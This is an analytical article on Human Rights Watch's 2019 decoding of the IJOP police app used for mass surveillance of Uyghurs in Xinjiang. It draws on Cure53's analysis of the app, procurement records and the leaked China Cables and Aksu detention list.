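# Human Rights Watch's 2019 analysis of the police app behind mass surveillance in Xinjiang

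## Xinjiang's policing platform and what was known of it by 2018

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) is a computer system that police in Xinjiang, in the far north-west of China, use to gather data about residents and alert officers to people, vehicles and events. Police and other officials exchange information with it through a phone app. In May 2019 Human Rights Watch, a rights organisation based in New York, published *China's Algorithms of Repression*, an analysis of that app's code. It was the organisation's second report on the platform. The first, published in February 2018, used procurement notices, official media and interviews to describe much of the system, but not the rules by which it picks people out.

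### The region and the Strike Hard Campaign

Xinjiang is home to the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people who speak a Turkic language, and to several smaller Turkic Muslim groups. Human Rights Watch puts their combined population at 13 million; its 2018 figure for the region's Muslim minorities was 11 million. Relations with the state have long been bad. After riots in Urumqi, the regional capital, in 2009, the government hired more police and stepped up surveillance. In 2014 a bombing hit a market there. The government calls such violence terrorism and blames some of it on foreign groups. Outsiders can't easily check these claims because the state tightly controls information about the violence. Some incidents may have grown out of local or even personal grievances.

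In May 2014 the government began its "Strike Hard Campaign against Violent Terrorism". The campaign officially targets separatism, terrorism and extremism, but Chinese law defines the last two so loosely that the authorities can punish people for having an "abnormal" beard or giving a baby an overly religious name. Millward and Peterson (2020), writing for the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, argue that the Communist Party borrowed the language of the "Global War on Terror" to present all Uyghur resistance as terrorism.

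The campaign became much harsher after August 2016, when Chen Quanguo moved from Tibet to become party secretary, the most powerful official in Xinjiang. According to *Developing technological totalitarianism in Tibet*, by the advocacy group International Campaign for Tibet, Chen had built a surveillance "grid" in Tibet that first profiled people the state distrusted, such as former political prisoners and Tibetans who had returned from India. Beijing had already tried the grid idea in 2004, but Chen did bring to Xinjiang the dense network of street-corner police stations he had used in Tibet.

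Residents had to pass through checkpoints on roads and in train stations, and show an identity card to buy a knife or fuel. *This Is What A 21st-Century Police State Really Looks Like*, a report from Kashgar that the Uyghur Human Rights Project reposted, describes armed officers at checkpoints searching phones for banned apps and religious language. The authorities also took DNA samples, fingerprints and iris scans from residents aged 12 to 65. Since 2014 they have sent about 200,000 officials to visit families and report on them, as often as daily if they consider a family politically untrustworthy. Another program, begun in October 2016, requires officials to stay regularly in Muslim homes.

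Much of this policing relies on the hukou, China's household registration, which ties each person to a registered place of residence. Under Mao, the police could detain anyone who left that place. Those controls largely lapsed after 1979, when the economy needed mobile workers. In Xinjiang, the police again treat living away from one's registered address as a reason to watch someone.

The authorities also hold people without charge or trial in political education camps, which the government calls vocational training centres. In early 2018 nobody outside knew how many people were in them. Human Rights Watch estimated that the authorities had sent tens of thousands there since about April 2016. Radio Free Asia's *China Sets Up 'Big Data' System For Preventive Policing in Xinjiang*, published the same week, cited a security official's figure of around 120,000 for Kashgar prefecture alone. By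 2019 credible estimates had reached one million. (The government's own count of terrorists arrested in Xinjiang since 2014 was just under 13,000.) Because the figures varied so widely, any statement about how many detentions the IJOP had contributed to could only be rough.

### Where the IJOP came from

China's police had wanted something like the IJOP for years. Around 2000 the Ministry of Public Security launched the Golden Shield Project to link police forces across the country, pool their records on "integrated information platforms" and set up command centres to analyse them. In 2003 the ministry began to adopt "intelligence-led policing", a British model from the 1990s that puts intelligence at the centre of decisions from headquarters down to the officer on patrol. The ministry was trying to fix poor sharing of records between different parts of the police. Public and private services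 both record people's national identity card numbers, so an official who has someone's number can link that person's records across services.

The contractor was China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned company that makes radar and electronic warfare systems for the Chinese military. *China Tries Its Hand at Pre-Crime* (Oster, 2016), a Bloomberg Businessweek article, reported that the Party had told CETC to write software that would predict terrorist acts from data on ordinary people's jobs, hobbies and spending. CETC's chief engineer, Wu Manqing, said the software would cross-reference bank accounts, employment, consumption and camera footage to build a profile of a person, then flag anything unusual. Wu's examples were a poor villager who suddenly has a lot of money in the bank and someone with no relatives overseas who often telephones foreigners. Another CETC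 executive, who declined to be named, said the company would test the software first in regions with ethnic unrest, mentioning Xinjiang and Tibet.

The dates in the sources don't quite agree. Oster reports that CETC got the job in October 2014 and that Wu talked about it at a conference in December, while Human Rights Watch cites a CETC press conference in March 2016. The company may have announced it more than once. If the earlier date is right, the project began a few months into the Strike Hard Campaign and nearly two years before Chen arrived, so Chen would have inherited it.

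Some of the experts Oster spoke to doubted that such prediction could work at all. Jim Harper of the Cato Institute, a US think tank, argued that there are too few terrorist acts for data to show what preparing for one looks like, and that more data about everybody else doesn't help. This seems right. Unfortunately, software that cannot learn what a terrorist looks like can still pick out people who are unusual, and Wu's two examples show nothing more than that. Lokman Tsui, a communications scholar in Hong Kong, thought that if anyone could make such a system work it would be China, where weak privacy protection lets engineers experiment on a great deal of data, but that data would not make up for the shortage of terrorist cases Harper described.

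From August 2016, the Xinjiang police posted procurement notices for a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP). The term "integrated joint operations" comes from Chinese military doctrine, where it refers to forces that fight through one shared network of sensors, communications and command. The notices list the supplier as the Xinjiang Lianhai Cangzhi Company, a wholly owned subsidiary of CETC. This is about as firm as evidence on the IJOP gets, because the police had little apparent reason to name the wrong supplier in their own purchasing papers. Another CETC company, HBFEC, wrote the phone app. The IJOP is very likely the system Wu had been describing, though this is an inference from the shared contractor, purpose and region.

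In July 2017, CETC also set up a research institute in Urumqi with a unit of the Xinjiang police and the People's Public Security University of China, to help the authorities find "hidden social security incidents" in their data.

### Hikvision's contract

CETC is also the main owner of Hikvision, the world's largest maker of surveillance cameras. One of CETC's research institutes founded Hikvision in 2001, according to Setiwaldi's *Surveillance Tech Series* (2023), written for the Uyghur Human Rights Project.

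Hikvision's link to the IJOP became public in June 2018 in Foreign Policy magazine's article *In China's Far West, Companies Cash in on Surveillance Program*, which looked at the firms for which Xinjiang had become both a lucrative market and a place to test equipment. Human Rights Watch had found that Hikvision won a 2017 contract to supply equipment for the IJOP. *Hikvision, Xinjiang, Uyghurs & Human Rights Abuses*, Healy's white paper for the surveillance research firm IPVM, credits Human Rights Watch with the finding and says only that "some evidence" ties Hikvision directly to the platform's construction. It also cites a 2018 job advertisement in which an Urumqi technology company said it was working with CETC and Hikvision to build and run "the overall project" and referred to a 2016 order to speed up the IJOP in 60 pilot counties. An advertisement by a third company would be weak evidence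 by itself, but it is consistent with the contract.

Hikvision's wider business in the region is much better documented. *Recommendation to exclude Hangzhou Hikvision Digital Technology Co Ltd from investment* (2020), by the council that advises Norway's sovereign wealth fund on ethics, describes five surveillance contracts that Hikvision signed with authorities in Xinjiang in 2017. They were worth about 1.86 billion yuan (some $275 million), and Hikvision confirmed them in its half-year report for 2019. The Moyu county contract covered around 35,000 cameras in schools, streets and offices, and facial recognition at 967 mosques. Two of the five contracts included surveillance systems for detention camps. Hikvision was also to operate and maintain what it installed for a decade or more, which makes it hard to see the company as only a seller of cameras. Dooley (2018), in *Chinese firms cash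 in on Xinjiang's growing police state*, a report from Moyu for the news agency AFP, described cameras trained on imams at prayer and on people eating in restaurants. Axios' *Hikvision internal review found contracts targeted Uyghurs* (2023) quotes a recording of a lawyer whom Hikvision hired to review the contracts. The lawyer said that the company had bid for about 15 projects in Xinjiang to win these five, and that the wording of the Moyu contract, which singled out Uyghurs, was the most worrying. Hikvision has since told the Norwegian council that it is no longer involved in any of the five.

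None of this established what the IJOP did with the pictures, since a contract for cameras shows only that they were installed. The first evidence that the platform processed number plates from Hikvision cameras came from leaked police files, which Axios' *Hikvision cameras help Xinjiang police ensnare Uyghurs* (2022) reported on.

### The release of February 2018

Human Rights Watch published the first detailed public account of the platform, *China: Big Data Fuels Crackdown in Minority Region*, in late February 2018. It drew on the procurement notices, Chinese state media, posts by official work teams, and interviews with people who had lived under the system or seen it in use.

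According to the notices, the IJOP takes in footage from cameras, some with facial recognition or night vision, at places the police consider sensitive: supermarkets, schools, entertainment venues and the homes of religious figures. It also collects the unique addresses of nearby phones and computers through devices called "wifi sniffers". Checkpoints and the visitor registration systems of gated residential compounds send it number plates and identity card numbers. Vehicle checkpoints also receive warnings from the IJOP in real time so that officers can stop a particular person. According to official reports, the system also draws on records the state already held on vehicle ownership, health, family planning, banking and court cases. Officials also had to enter anything "unusual" they noticed on home visits. One interviewee said they would record that a person owned many books unless the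 person had a good reason, such as being a teacher.

Procurement notices are good evidence that the police wanted a system of this design and were paying for it, but weaker evidence that it all worked. ChinaFile's *Xinjiang Shawan County Smart (Safe) Project Feasibility Study* presents a 2017 procurement file from a Xinjiang county police bureau as a description of what officials hoped to buy. When ChinaFile, an online magazine about China, analysed some 76,000 procurement notices nationwide, it judged the coordination of the resulting equipment "partial at best". There is some corroboration for individual items. IPVM's *Evidence of Dahua's Involvement In Xinjiang Surveillance* found mobile wifi sniffers in a separate Xinjiang tender, which confirms a purchase but does not show whether the sniffers' data reached the IJOP.

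The most serious claim in the release was that the IJOP's output led to detentions. According to official reports, the platform "pushes" names to police and to party and government officials, who must follow them up the same day, often with a visit. They weigh the IJOP's information against other information, such as the person's behaviour at political study meetings, and then decide whether to detain the person. Two work teams wrote of this stage that those "who ought to be taken, should be taken". Officials therefore made the decision, at least formally, but under instructions that favoured detention.

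Two people told Human Rights Watch they had seen the IJOP's interface generate lists of people for the police to round up. One of them had heard officers say that some of those listed would go to detention or to the camps. A third person, who had often seen the screens in a neighbourhood office, described an entry for every Uyghur in the district, with different colours for those in detention and those the authorities did not trust. An Urumqi businessman handed over a form he was required to fill in for the IJOP in 2017. It included questions about how often he prayed, at which mosque, where he had travelled, and whether the IJOP had already flagged him.

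These witnesses are few and anonymous, and readers cannot question them. Their accounts are believable because officials had written much the same in public. One post on the Chinese messaging service WeChat, about a purge of Uyghur officials whom the Party thought disloyal, said that the authorities had used the IJOP to analyse these officials before sending them to a county "training center". A work team might well exaggerate its own diligence, but it had no motive to make the system look bad. Together, the accounts and the post seem enough to show that IJOP lists led to detentions, but they gave no idea of how often this happened or what share of the people in the camps had got there this way. News outlets such as Hong Kong Free Press reported the findings but added no evidence of their own about the platform.

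The release had little information on what made the system flag someone. A work team had mentioned in August 2017 that the IJOP flagged villagers who let their mobile phones be cut off "without reason" by not paying the bill, and people whose calls "involve terrorism and violence". In a 2016 press article about an unnamed "big data platform" in one county, which may or may not have been part of the IJOP, a police researcher explained that if a farmer who normally bought 5 kilos of fertiliser suddenly bought 15, officers would call to check what it was for, and would lower the alert level if they found nothing wrong. Academic papers by police and CETC researchers discussed unusual electricity use, and one described a police list of 75 signs of religious extremism, including keeping a lot of food at home. Such papers are evidence of what the designers were thinking about, but not of what anyone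 had programmed.

Human Rights Watch wrote that most of its sources gave little detail on how the IJOP analysed its data. It also could not say whether the platform had access to the DNA and voice samples that the police were collecting, or how it related to the "Police Cloud" systems in other parts of China. More pressingly for people living in Xinjiang, no one outside the system could name a specific act that would set off an IJOP alert, apart from the unpaid phone bill and the suspect call. Nor did anyone outside know what an officer saw on the phone when an alert arrived, what questions the officer had to ask at the door, or which answers would close the case.

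## How the app was decoded in 2018 and 2019, and what it showed

In early 2018 Maya Wang, Human Rights Watch's senior China researcher, was looking for more material on the IJOP when she found the police app. Anyone could download it then, Wang says in *China's 'Big Brother' App* (2019), a Human Rights Watch interview about the research. According to the code, the first version came out in December 2016. Human Rights Watch decoded version 2.1.2.7762, dated 20 November 2017. It contained the forms and menus that officers used at people's doors, which the sources behind the February 2018 release had lacked.

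### Opening the app

Anyone could download the IJOP app, and it could have been a fake, so Human Rights Watch checked where it came from. Developers sign Android apps with a digital certificate that outsiders can't easily forge. The IJOP app's certificate matched the one on an officially released HBFEC app that Wang's team found on a Chinese government website. The IJOP app's code also contained an HBFEC copyright line. CETC founded HBFEC and owned all of it until 2017, when it sold most of the company but kept nearly 40 percent through two of its research institutes.

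The certificate shows who made the app, but not whether police in Xinjiang used it. For evidence of its use, Human Rights Watch relied on a man who knew the app and had helped with the organisation's earlier research. He recognised the screenshots. Local governments had also posted online about training their officials to use an IJOP app. CETC and HBFEC did not answer a February 2019 letter asking them to confirm their role, but the evidence that the app was genuine still seems strong.

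Human Rights Watch's information security director, Seamus Tuohy, first pulled the Chinese text out of the app. Wang could read phrases such as "religious atmosphere", "package delivery" and "arrest", but couldn't tell how they fitted together. Human Rights Watch then brought in Cure53, a security company in Berlin, to reverse engineer the app, which means taking it apart to learn from its code and data what it does. The Open Technology Fund, a US-government-financed programme that supports internet freedom, paid for the work.

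Cure53 spent ten days on the app in late November 2018. Cure53's *Analysis-Report Chinese Police App “IJOP”* (2018) describes how the team decompiled the app, turning the file on the phone back into something close to its original code. The team then built a modified copy, in Chinese and in English, that let Wang open screens an officer would normally reach only after logging in. Nobody logged in or contacted the IJOP's servers, because Human Rights Watch had no password and Cure53 did not want to alert the people running the system. As a result, some screens came up blank or crashed, so Cure53 searched the code for the fields that those forms would send.

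Cure53's staff couldn't read Chinese and Wang couldn't read code, so each had to correct the other's guesses. When Cure53 opened a screen with "tools" in its name, it found a list of the apps on a person's phone. Human Rights Watch had thought the screen might be for recording sharpening tools. Cure53 also found code for looking up books but nothing that used it, though Human Rights Watch had suspected that officers could scan books to check for banned titles.

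Cure53 listed 24 findings and graded each by how strongly it indicated a human rights violation under the European Convention on Human Rights. In the index, Cure53 labels 3 findings "proven" (the code and the screen clearly indicated a violation), 1 "evident" (the code strongly suggested one), 15 "assumed" (there were signs of a violation but the context was unknown) and 5 "unclear" (an initial suspicion had not held up). In the introduction, it reports four proven cases, perhaps because it counts the evident one.

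Most of the findings graded "assumed" concern forms whose fields Cure53 listed one by one, so the doubt is about what the police did with the data, not whether the forms existed. Two of the three "proven" findings come from the same form, the one for electricity use. Cure53 left the final legal judgement to others, so its review is better evidence of what the app contained than of which laws it broke.

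### What officials had to record

The app's first function is to collect personal data. An official picks the occasion from a menu: a home visit, a stop on the street, a "political education camp", registration for travel abroad, or contact with someone who has Xinjiang household registration (hukou) but lives elsewhere in China. Users with higher access rights get a sixth option, for foreigners who have entered Xinjiang. The official then enters details such as height, blood type and political affiliation, and the app sends them to the central IJOP.

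Human Rights Watch's *How Mass Surveillance Works in Xinjiang, China* (2019) includes a person's "religious atmosphere" among these details. Cure53 found that term in the app's database but not on any of its screens, so this item is less certain than the others. The central system also seems to draw on records of parcel deliveries, which include the recipient's phone number, x-ray images of the parcel, and photographs of it before and after opening.

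A further page has a menu of 36 "person types" to whom officials must pay special attention. Wang's team could not display this page and had to read it in the code. Human Rights Watch printed the whole list. Five of the types openly concern religion:

- unofficial imams
- people who went on the pilgrimage to Mecca without state permission
- followers of six scholars and intellectuals whom the authorities consider especially threatening
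- people who share or receive "Wahhabism", an ultra-conservative form of Islam
- people who collected money or materials for mosques "with enthusiasm"

Other types cover people with a record, such as those who served sentences over the 2009 Urumqi riots, and their families. People who have been through political education are another type, so release from a camp did not end official suspicion.

Many of the other types describe ordinary life. A person can fall under one by giving up a smartphone, having more children than the rules allow, coming home suddenly after a long absence, or selling everything and moving away. One type is for people who don't socialise with their neighbours, seldom use the front door and act suspiciously. Another is for those who, for no apparent reason, don't take up government benefits or join in activities that the Party organises. A third is for households whose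 electricity meter number is missing from the data that officials collected. Only a few types, such as the one for people who know how to weld and make explosives, are obviously connected with violence.

The second function is filing reports. An official who notices a suspicious person, vehicle, object or event writes a description, adds the location and any identity card or number plate, and can attach photographs or sound recordings. Officials largely decide for themselves what counts as suspicious.

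### Investigative missions

The third function lets the central IJOP send an officer an "investigative mission", an order to check a person, vehicle or event and report back on a form. HBFEC's programmers had left two invented examples in the code. In one, a suspicious man "has repeatedly appeared in inappropriate locations" and looks strongly religious. In the other, an officer must find out whether a man with a Uyghur name still lives in Urumqi, and look into his family.

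Many missions begin when the system loses track of a phone, vehicle or identity card. An officer then has to find out why it went "off-grid" and choose a reason. The reasons for a vehicle include a sale, a loan and a repair. Those for an identity card include school, hospital, travel, criminal detention and "subjected to political education". There is also an option for people who have left Xinjiang, which Human Rights Watch points out would be unnecessary if the IJOP were connected to police systems elsewhere in China. By the same reasoning, the IJOP may not have received reliable records from the camps in late 2017, so an officer could apparently be ordered to trace someone whom other officials had locked up.

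Other missions begin when the IJOP sends an alert that someone is using another person's car, identity card or phone. Drivers have had to swipe an identity card to buy fuel since July 2016, and the IJOP compares the buyer with the car's registered owner. A young woman whom Human Rights Watch calls Aylin described what such checks can lead to. Police called her mother and asked how long she had had her phone number, then told her that her answer was wrong. Frightened, her mother got a new SIM card with her son's identity card and used it to call Aylin abroad. Two days later the authorities detained both mother and son.

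Human Rights Watch could not establish how the system detects a borrowed phone. One plausible explanation is the "data doors" at some checkpoints. These gates scan faces and identity cards, and also secretly collect the unique identifying numbers of people's phones. The IJOP can then pick out, or "match", someone passing through by card, face or phone.

A person can also come under suspicion because of family and friends. A category called the "Four Associations" covers people linked to the clues of a case, to someone on the run, to someone abroad, or to someone the authorities are watching especially closely. Cure53's list of fields for this alert includes the number and duration of contacts and details of shared journeys, which suggests the IJOP used phone and travel records to measure these links. A separate alert covers relatives of people who have just opened a new phone account, left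 the country three days ago, or stayed abroad for more than 30 days. The app then suggests questions for the officer to ask, such as why the relative got a new number.

Several missions involve searching a phone. The app lists 51 network tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp, Telegram, Skype, iMessage and many virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt a user's traffic and get around censorship. Using these tools is not a crime under Chinese law. Human Rights Watch reports finding the word "terrorism" on only one form, part of a crackdown on phone content with the code name "913". This seems inconsistent with another menu it quotes, for travellers who have stayed abroad too long, which includes "violent terrorism audio-visuals". Even counting both, terrorism rarely appears in the app, although the app is part of a campaign against it.

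The harshest instructions concern people whom the system matches at a checkpoint. The code contains three possible actions: collect information, hold the person for interrogation, or arrest the person immediately. Cure53 thought that headquarters chose the action, though officers might be able to change it. In the code Cure53 reproduced, if the arrest section of the officer's form is on the screen and its box is empty, the app prompts the officer to confirm the arrest, so the programmers seem to have treated an arrest as a task to complete, at least on this form.

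Alim, a former detainee, described being the subject of such a match. For a week after his release he could go anywhere. Then an orange alarm went off as he entered a mall, and police took him to a station and advised him to stay out of public places. They told him the list changed every day.

### One alert from start to finish

The app shows that someone had turned the interest of police and CETC researchers in unusual electricity use into a police routine.

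The central system appears to draw on a database of household electricity use. When it classes a household's use as unusual, it sends an alert to an officer's phone with the dates and the meter reading. The officer investigates and picks an explanation from a menu: the household has bought new appliances, is renovating, belongs to a farmer, or has cutting or welding tools or other equipment with no reasonable domestic use. The last two choices are "no explanation", which counts as suspicious, and "other". If the alert was a mistake, the officer can enter the correct meter reading, according to Cure53. Finally, the officer decides whether the police should open an "in-depth investigation", and if so, why.

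Cure53 noted that police might justify such checks as a way to find indoor cannabis farms or cryptocurrency mining, but neither appears on the menu. The mention of tools suggests that the designers were thinking of home-made weapons. Much also depends on the officer, since a family that has bought a heater can clear itself by saying so if the officer believes it. The app does not show how much electricity is too much, or what happens to a household after the officer refers it to the police.

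Officers had reasons to be strict. On a screen called "leader supervision", their superiors could follow their progress with IJOP tasks, and another called "my score" rated them on it, though the screenshots don't show how the score worked. The app also recorded an officer's location with each submission. One official lamented that colleagues' eyes were "tired and reddened" from working so hard on IJOP tasks. Under the Strike Hard Campaign, the authorities also detained officials they considered disloyal, and officials from ethnic minorities were in particular danger. Officers therefore took a personal risk by clearing a suspect but not by referring one, which probably led to more referrals.

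### What the code could not show

Human Rights Watch examined only the app, not the central IJOP, which it called "largely a black box". Much of what it could see looked like simple if-then rules, such as investigating a driver who is not the vehicle's registered owner. These rules fall short of predicting terrorist acts, which CETC had set out to do. Human Rights Watch concluded that the system might be less sophisticated than the authorities advertised, and Wang called it "crude and labor-intensive".

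The if-then reading is convincing for borrowed cars and long trips, because the condition appears in the alert itself. It is weaker for electricity use and for the "watch lists", which the code does not define. The phone receives only the result, which either a simple cut-off or a complicated statistical model could produce. Human Rights Watch left open how far the central system used big data algorithms.

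Most of the criteria are neutral on ethnicity and religion, and none of the 36 person types names an ethnic group. Local governments had also told officials to collect data from "everyone in every household". Human Rights Watch concluded that the IJOP gathers data on everyone in Xinjiang, which seems right. But the police may not have treated everyone alike. Rules about foreign contacts fall hardest on people with family abroad, and officers decide whose explanations to accept. The copy of the app held no records of real cases, so it could not show whom officers visited.

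The app's code also could not show who was sent to a camp, or why. The app instructs officers to check people and, for some matched people, to interrogate or arrest them, but Human Rights Watch had to rely on interviews to learn what happened next. A woman it calls Inzhu said that the authorities found WhatsApp on her husband's phone and demanded a receipt to prove that it had come with the phone. She sent one, and shortly afterwards they took him to a camp. Her account is consistent with the code, which lists WhatsApp, but nobody outside the system could tell whether an IJOP alert had played any part. Documents linking the platform to detentions leaked only later.

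### The Megvii correction

The first edition of the report, published on 2 May 2019, wrongly stated that the app used facial recognition technology from Face++, a brand of the Beijing company Megvii, to compare a face with an identity photo or to compare the pictures on two documents. A footnote added that companies must buy a licence to use Face++, which implied that Megvii had licensed it for use in the app. Human Rights Watch also urged Face++, among other companies, to make sure it was not supporting the Strike Hard Campaign.

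The day before the report was published, Megvii told Human Rights Watch that it had no relationship with the IJOP. In a Bloomberg story reprinted by the Macau Daily Times, the company said it did not know why its technology was in the app and complained that it had not seen the full report in advance. It acknowledged a contract with CETC for a Face++ licence, but said this was for e-government services such as paying bills. In a later version of the story, Bloomberg reported that Megvii had granted no licences related to the IJOP app.

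Human Rights Watch first published a clarification, quoted in the South China Morning Post's *Rising Chinese AI star Megvii gets caught in the US-China tech war*. In it, the organization conceded that its original wording "did not precisely convey our analysis". It said that the Face++ code might have remained in the app unused, and that it would draw no conclusion about Megvii's role for the time being.

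On 27 May Megvii contacted Human Rights Watch again, having found from its access logs that the Face++ account in the app's code had never been active. Human Rights Watch then confirmed that the Face++ code in the log-in function did not work, and corrected the report in early June. Its *Corrections* page explains that Megvii "seems not to have collaborated" in the version of the app it had studied, so it removed the company's name from the recommendations. Dai's *AI unicorn Megvii not behind app used for surveillance in Xinjiang* presented this as a retreat from the original claim. Bloomberg's *Rights Group Corrects Report Tying Megvii to Xinjiang Police* noted that Human Rights Watch stood by the thrust of its report.

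The corrected text no longer names the company behind the facial recognition, but it still describes a function that compares a person's face with an identity photo. Human Rights Watch had assumed that code present in the app was in use. Cure53 had avoided this mistake with the book scanner, but none of its 24 findings dealt with Face++. Other parts of the app could also have been unused, since a developer can leave in a form that no officer ever opens. This is less likely for the main findings, because the person types and mission forms were specific to policing in Xinjiang, while Face++ was a ready-made component from another company. Former residents had also described officials asking much the same questions.

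## What later leaks and inquiries added, and how China answered the evidence

In November 2019, six months after the analysis of the app, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) published the "China Cables", a set of secret Chinese documents. They include a manual for running the camps and four short bulletins from June 2017, in which Xinjiang's security command told local officials whom the IJOP had flagged and what to do about them. The bulletins gave the first official figures on what happened to people after they were flagged.

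The papers reached the consortium through a chain of exiled Uyghurs, according to ICIJ's *Read the China Cables Documents*. James Mulvenon, who works for a US intelligence contractor and specialises in authenticating classified Chinese documents, found that the papers followed the official templates exactly. Adrian Zenz, a researcher at the Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation in Washington, also judged them genuine, as did unnamed intelligence sources. Zhu Hailun was then the region's top security official, and two people who said they had seen his signature recognised it on the documents.

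Outsiders cannot question most of these people, but they can compare the text with the app. One bulletin mentions an operation called "9.13", which matches the code name "913" in the app. The match is weak evidence on its own, because a forger could have taken the name from Human Rights Watch's report. Later leaks, which reached journalists by other routes, are stronger evidence because they describe the same routine of alerts, checks and detentions.

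### One week in June 2017

The most informative of the four is the Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017). It covers 19 to 25 June 2017 in the southern Xinjiang prefectures of Kashgar, Hotan, Aksu and Kizilsu. That week, the IJOP gave local governments the names of 24,412 "suspicious persons". Officials checked them, and the Command added up the results.

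| Outcome | People | Share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Camp ("education and training") | 15,683 | 64% |
| Criminal detention | 706 | 3% |
| Preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 9% |
| "Temporarily unable to be detained" | 5,508 | 23% |
| No outcome given | 419 | 2% |

Officials therefore detained about two in three of the people the system named, sending 22 to a camp for each one they held as a criminal suspect. The Irish Times' *China Cables* reported that the authorities thought almost everyone on the list worthy of detention. That is fair if we include the 5,508 people whom officials could not detain for the time being, which brings the share to nearly 90 percent.

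The Command's list of difficulties suggests that most of these 5,508 had escaped for practical reasons. Some had moved away, and some names belonged to dead people whose papers somebody else was using. But the list also mentions public officials and university students, who were "difficult to handle". A public official could write a guarantee at work if the check found no breach of the rules, and a student could get off with "criticism and education guidance", but the Command made no such provision for farmers or traders.

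The bulletin also shows some of the central system's output, including the tags the IJOP attached to each person. The Command told officials to use the "harmful weights" of those tags to choose between criminal detention, a camp, interrogation and surveillance. It called for harsher treatment when one person, or members of one group, had several tags. Officials also had to enter anyone they found unreliable into the platform, which used those judgments as data for later alerts.

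The figures for each prefecture cast doubt on Mulvenon's claim to ICIJ that the IJOP is a "cybernetic brain" that substitutes artificial intelligence for human judgement. Hotan sent 75 percent of the people on its list to camps, while Kizilsu sent 28 percent. The system may have listed different sorts of people in each prefecture, but it seems at least as likely that local officials applied different standards.

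The prefecture figures add up to 24,612, 200 more than the stated total, and the English translation garbles some place names, but these errors hardly affect the overall shares. A bigger problem is that the figures cover a single week at the height of the campaign, so it would be a mistake to multiply them by 52 to get an annual total. The bulletin also doesn't explain why the IJOP flagged these people.

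The other three bulletins give more detail about the trigger. In the Command's Bulletin No. 9 (2017), the trigger is opening and closing an account at least three times on the same identity card, which at least 4,122 people had done since September 2015. In Bulletin No. 2 (2017), the trigger is contact with Chinese consulates. The IJOP had found 1,535 people from Xinjiang who had taken foreign nationality and then applied for Chinese visas, and 4,341 who had obtained documents at embassies and consulates abroad. Officials had to check all of them.

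The Command's Bulletin No. 20 (2017) is about Zapya, an app for sharing files between phones. The IJOP screened 1,869,310 Uyghur users and found 40,557 with "harmful tags", such as being an unofficial imam or knowing one. The bulletin counts just 32 people who had joined terrorist organisations. The Command ordered checks on the 40,557, about 2 percent of the users, who had a tag as well as the app. The bulletin therefore doesn't support ICIJ's claim that the system flagged hundreds of thousands of people merely for using popular apps.

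All of these searches count events and compare lists, which fits the simple if-then rules that Human Rights Watch had seen in the app. The searches were so dangerous because officials needed no evidence against a person to detain them. In Bulletins No. 2 and No. 20, the Command ordered officials to send people to a camp if they could not rule out suspicion.

### The reasons on the Aksu list

Bulletin No. 14 gives only totals, but a spreadsheet from Aksu prefecture provides some details about individuals. It names over 2,000 people whom the authorities detained between mid-2016 and late 2018, all apparently Uyghurs, and gives the reason for each detention in a sentence or two. An anonymous source in Xinjiang sent the spreadsheet to Radio Free Asia in late 2018, and Human Rights Watch published an analysis of it in December 2020.

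Human Rights Watch tested the list in several ways. Uyghurs abroad recognised 18 names as close relatives. Two of the nearly 200 identity numbers matched a blacklist kept by China's Supreme People's Court. Fourteen of the 27 Chinese mobile numbers led to WeChat accounts, mostly of people who seemed to be Uyghurs from Aksu. A search of a court verdict database for 20 people with recorded crimes found nothing, but the database has many gaps. The source of the list had also supplied recordings from inside a detention facility, with embedded coordinates that pointed to a known camp. None of these tests is decisive by itself, but a forger would have had trouble passing all of them.

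Human Rights Watch does not count how many entries mention the IJOP, but the file is titled "List of IJOP Trainees" and one column gives the batch in which the IJOP had picked the person out. This suggests that an alert preceded every detention on the list, although Human Rights Watch writes only that the IJOP "apparently" flagged these people.

Many of the reasons closely match the app:

- A woman whom Human Rights Watch calls Ms. T had "links to sensitive countries" because she had received four calls from a foreign number in March 2017. The list gives their length to the second. The app's alert for suspicious relationships has fields for just this. When Human Rights Watch rang the number, Ms. T's sister answered.
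- Some people had gone "off-grid", for instance by switching off their phones repeatedly. The app has a whole set of missions for finding such people.
- One person had lost an identity card that somebody else then used. In the app, a mismatch between card and user sends an officer to investigate. In Aksu it ended in a camp, for the person who had lost the card.

Other reasons for detention seem less likely to have come from a computer. Officials detained one man for not paying rent on his land, and another for having studied the Quran in the mid-1980s and let his wife wear a veil in the early 2000s. They detained a woman for one trip to Kashgar and one night in Hotan, both in 2013, before the IJOP existed. Either the system had taken in old records, or an alert prompted officials to add whatever they remembered or had on file.

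The list gives terrorism or extremism as the reason in about 10 percent of cases, but it contains no allegation that anyone had committed, plotted or supported violence. Four in five of these people were listed because a relative had shared forbidden content or been detained. Officials accused the rest, about 2 percent of the whole list, of downloading or sharing such content themselves.

The recorded reason for a detention may not always be the real one. An official who had worked with the IJOP told Human Rights Watch in 2019 that local authorities had arrest quotas, and that officials eventually began arresting drunkards, lazy people and those who argued with neighbours, and accusing them of extremism. If so, the quotas determined how many people were sent to the camps, and IJOP alerts were one way to find people to fill them.

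The same official said that officers later stopped taking the checks seriously. They asked leading questions ("you were working the fields?"), entered the answer and moved on, because there were too many tasks and everyone was tired. The pressure on officers to refer suspects, strong in 2017, had evidently weakened by then.

The Aksu list includes only people whom the authorities detained, so it cannot show how many others the IJOP flagged and officials left alone. The Karakax list, which leaked in early 2020 and dates from around June 2019, covers detainees with relatives abroad and concerns the later decision of whether to keep them in the camps. Human Rights Watch notes that the list mentions the IJOP repeatedly, so the platform could affect when people were released as well as whether they were detained.

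### Police files and the software behind the alerts

In January 2021 The Intercept, a US news site, reported on a much larger leak, a police database from Urumqi. Human Rights Watch used it in 2023 to study phone searches. Over nine months in 2017 and 2018, police in the city made nearly 11 million searches of 1.2 million phones for files on a master list of "violent and terrorist" material. They found matches on about 1,400 phones, and more than half of the matching files were ordinary religious material, such as readings of the Quran. These findings provide little information about the IJOP, but they suggest that an entry such as "extremist" content on the Aksu list might have referred to similar material.

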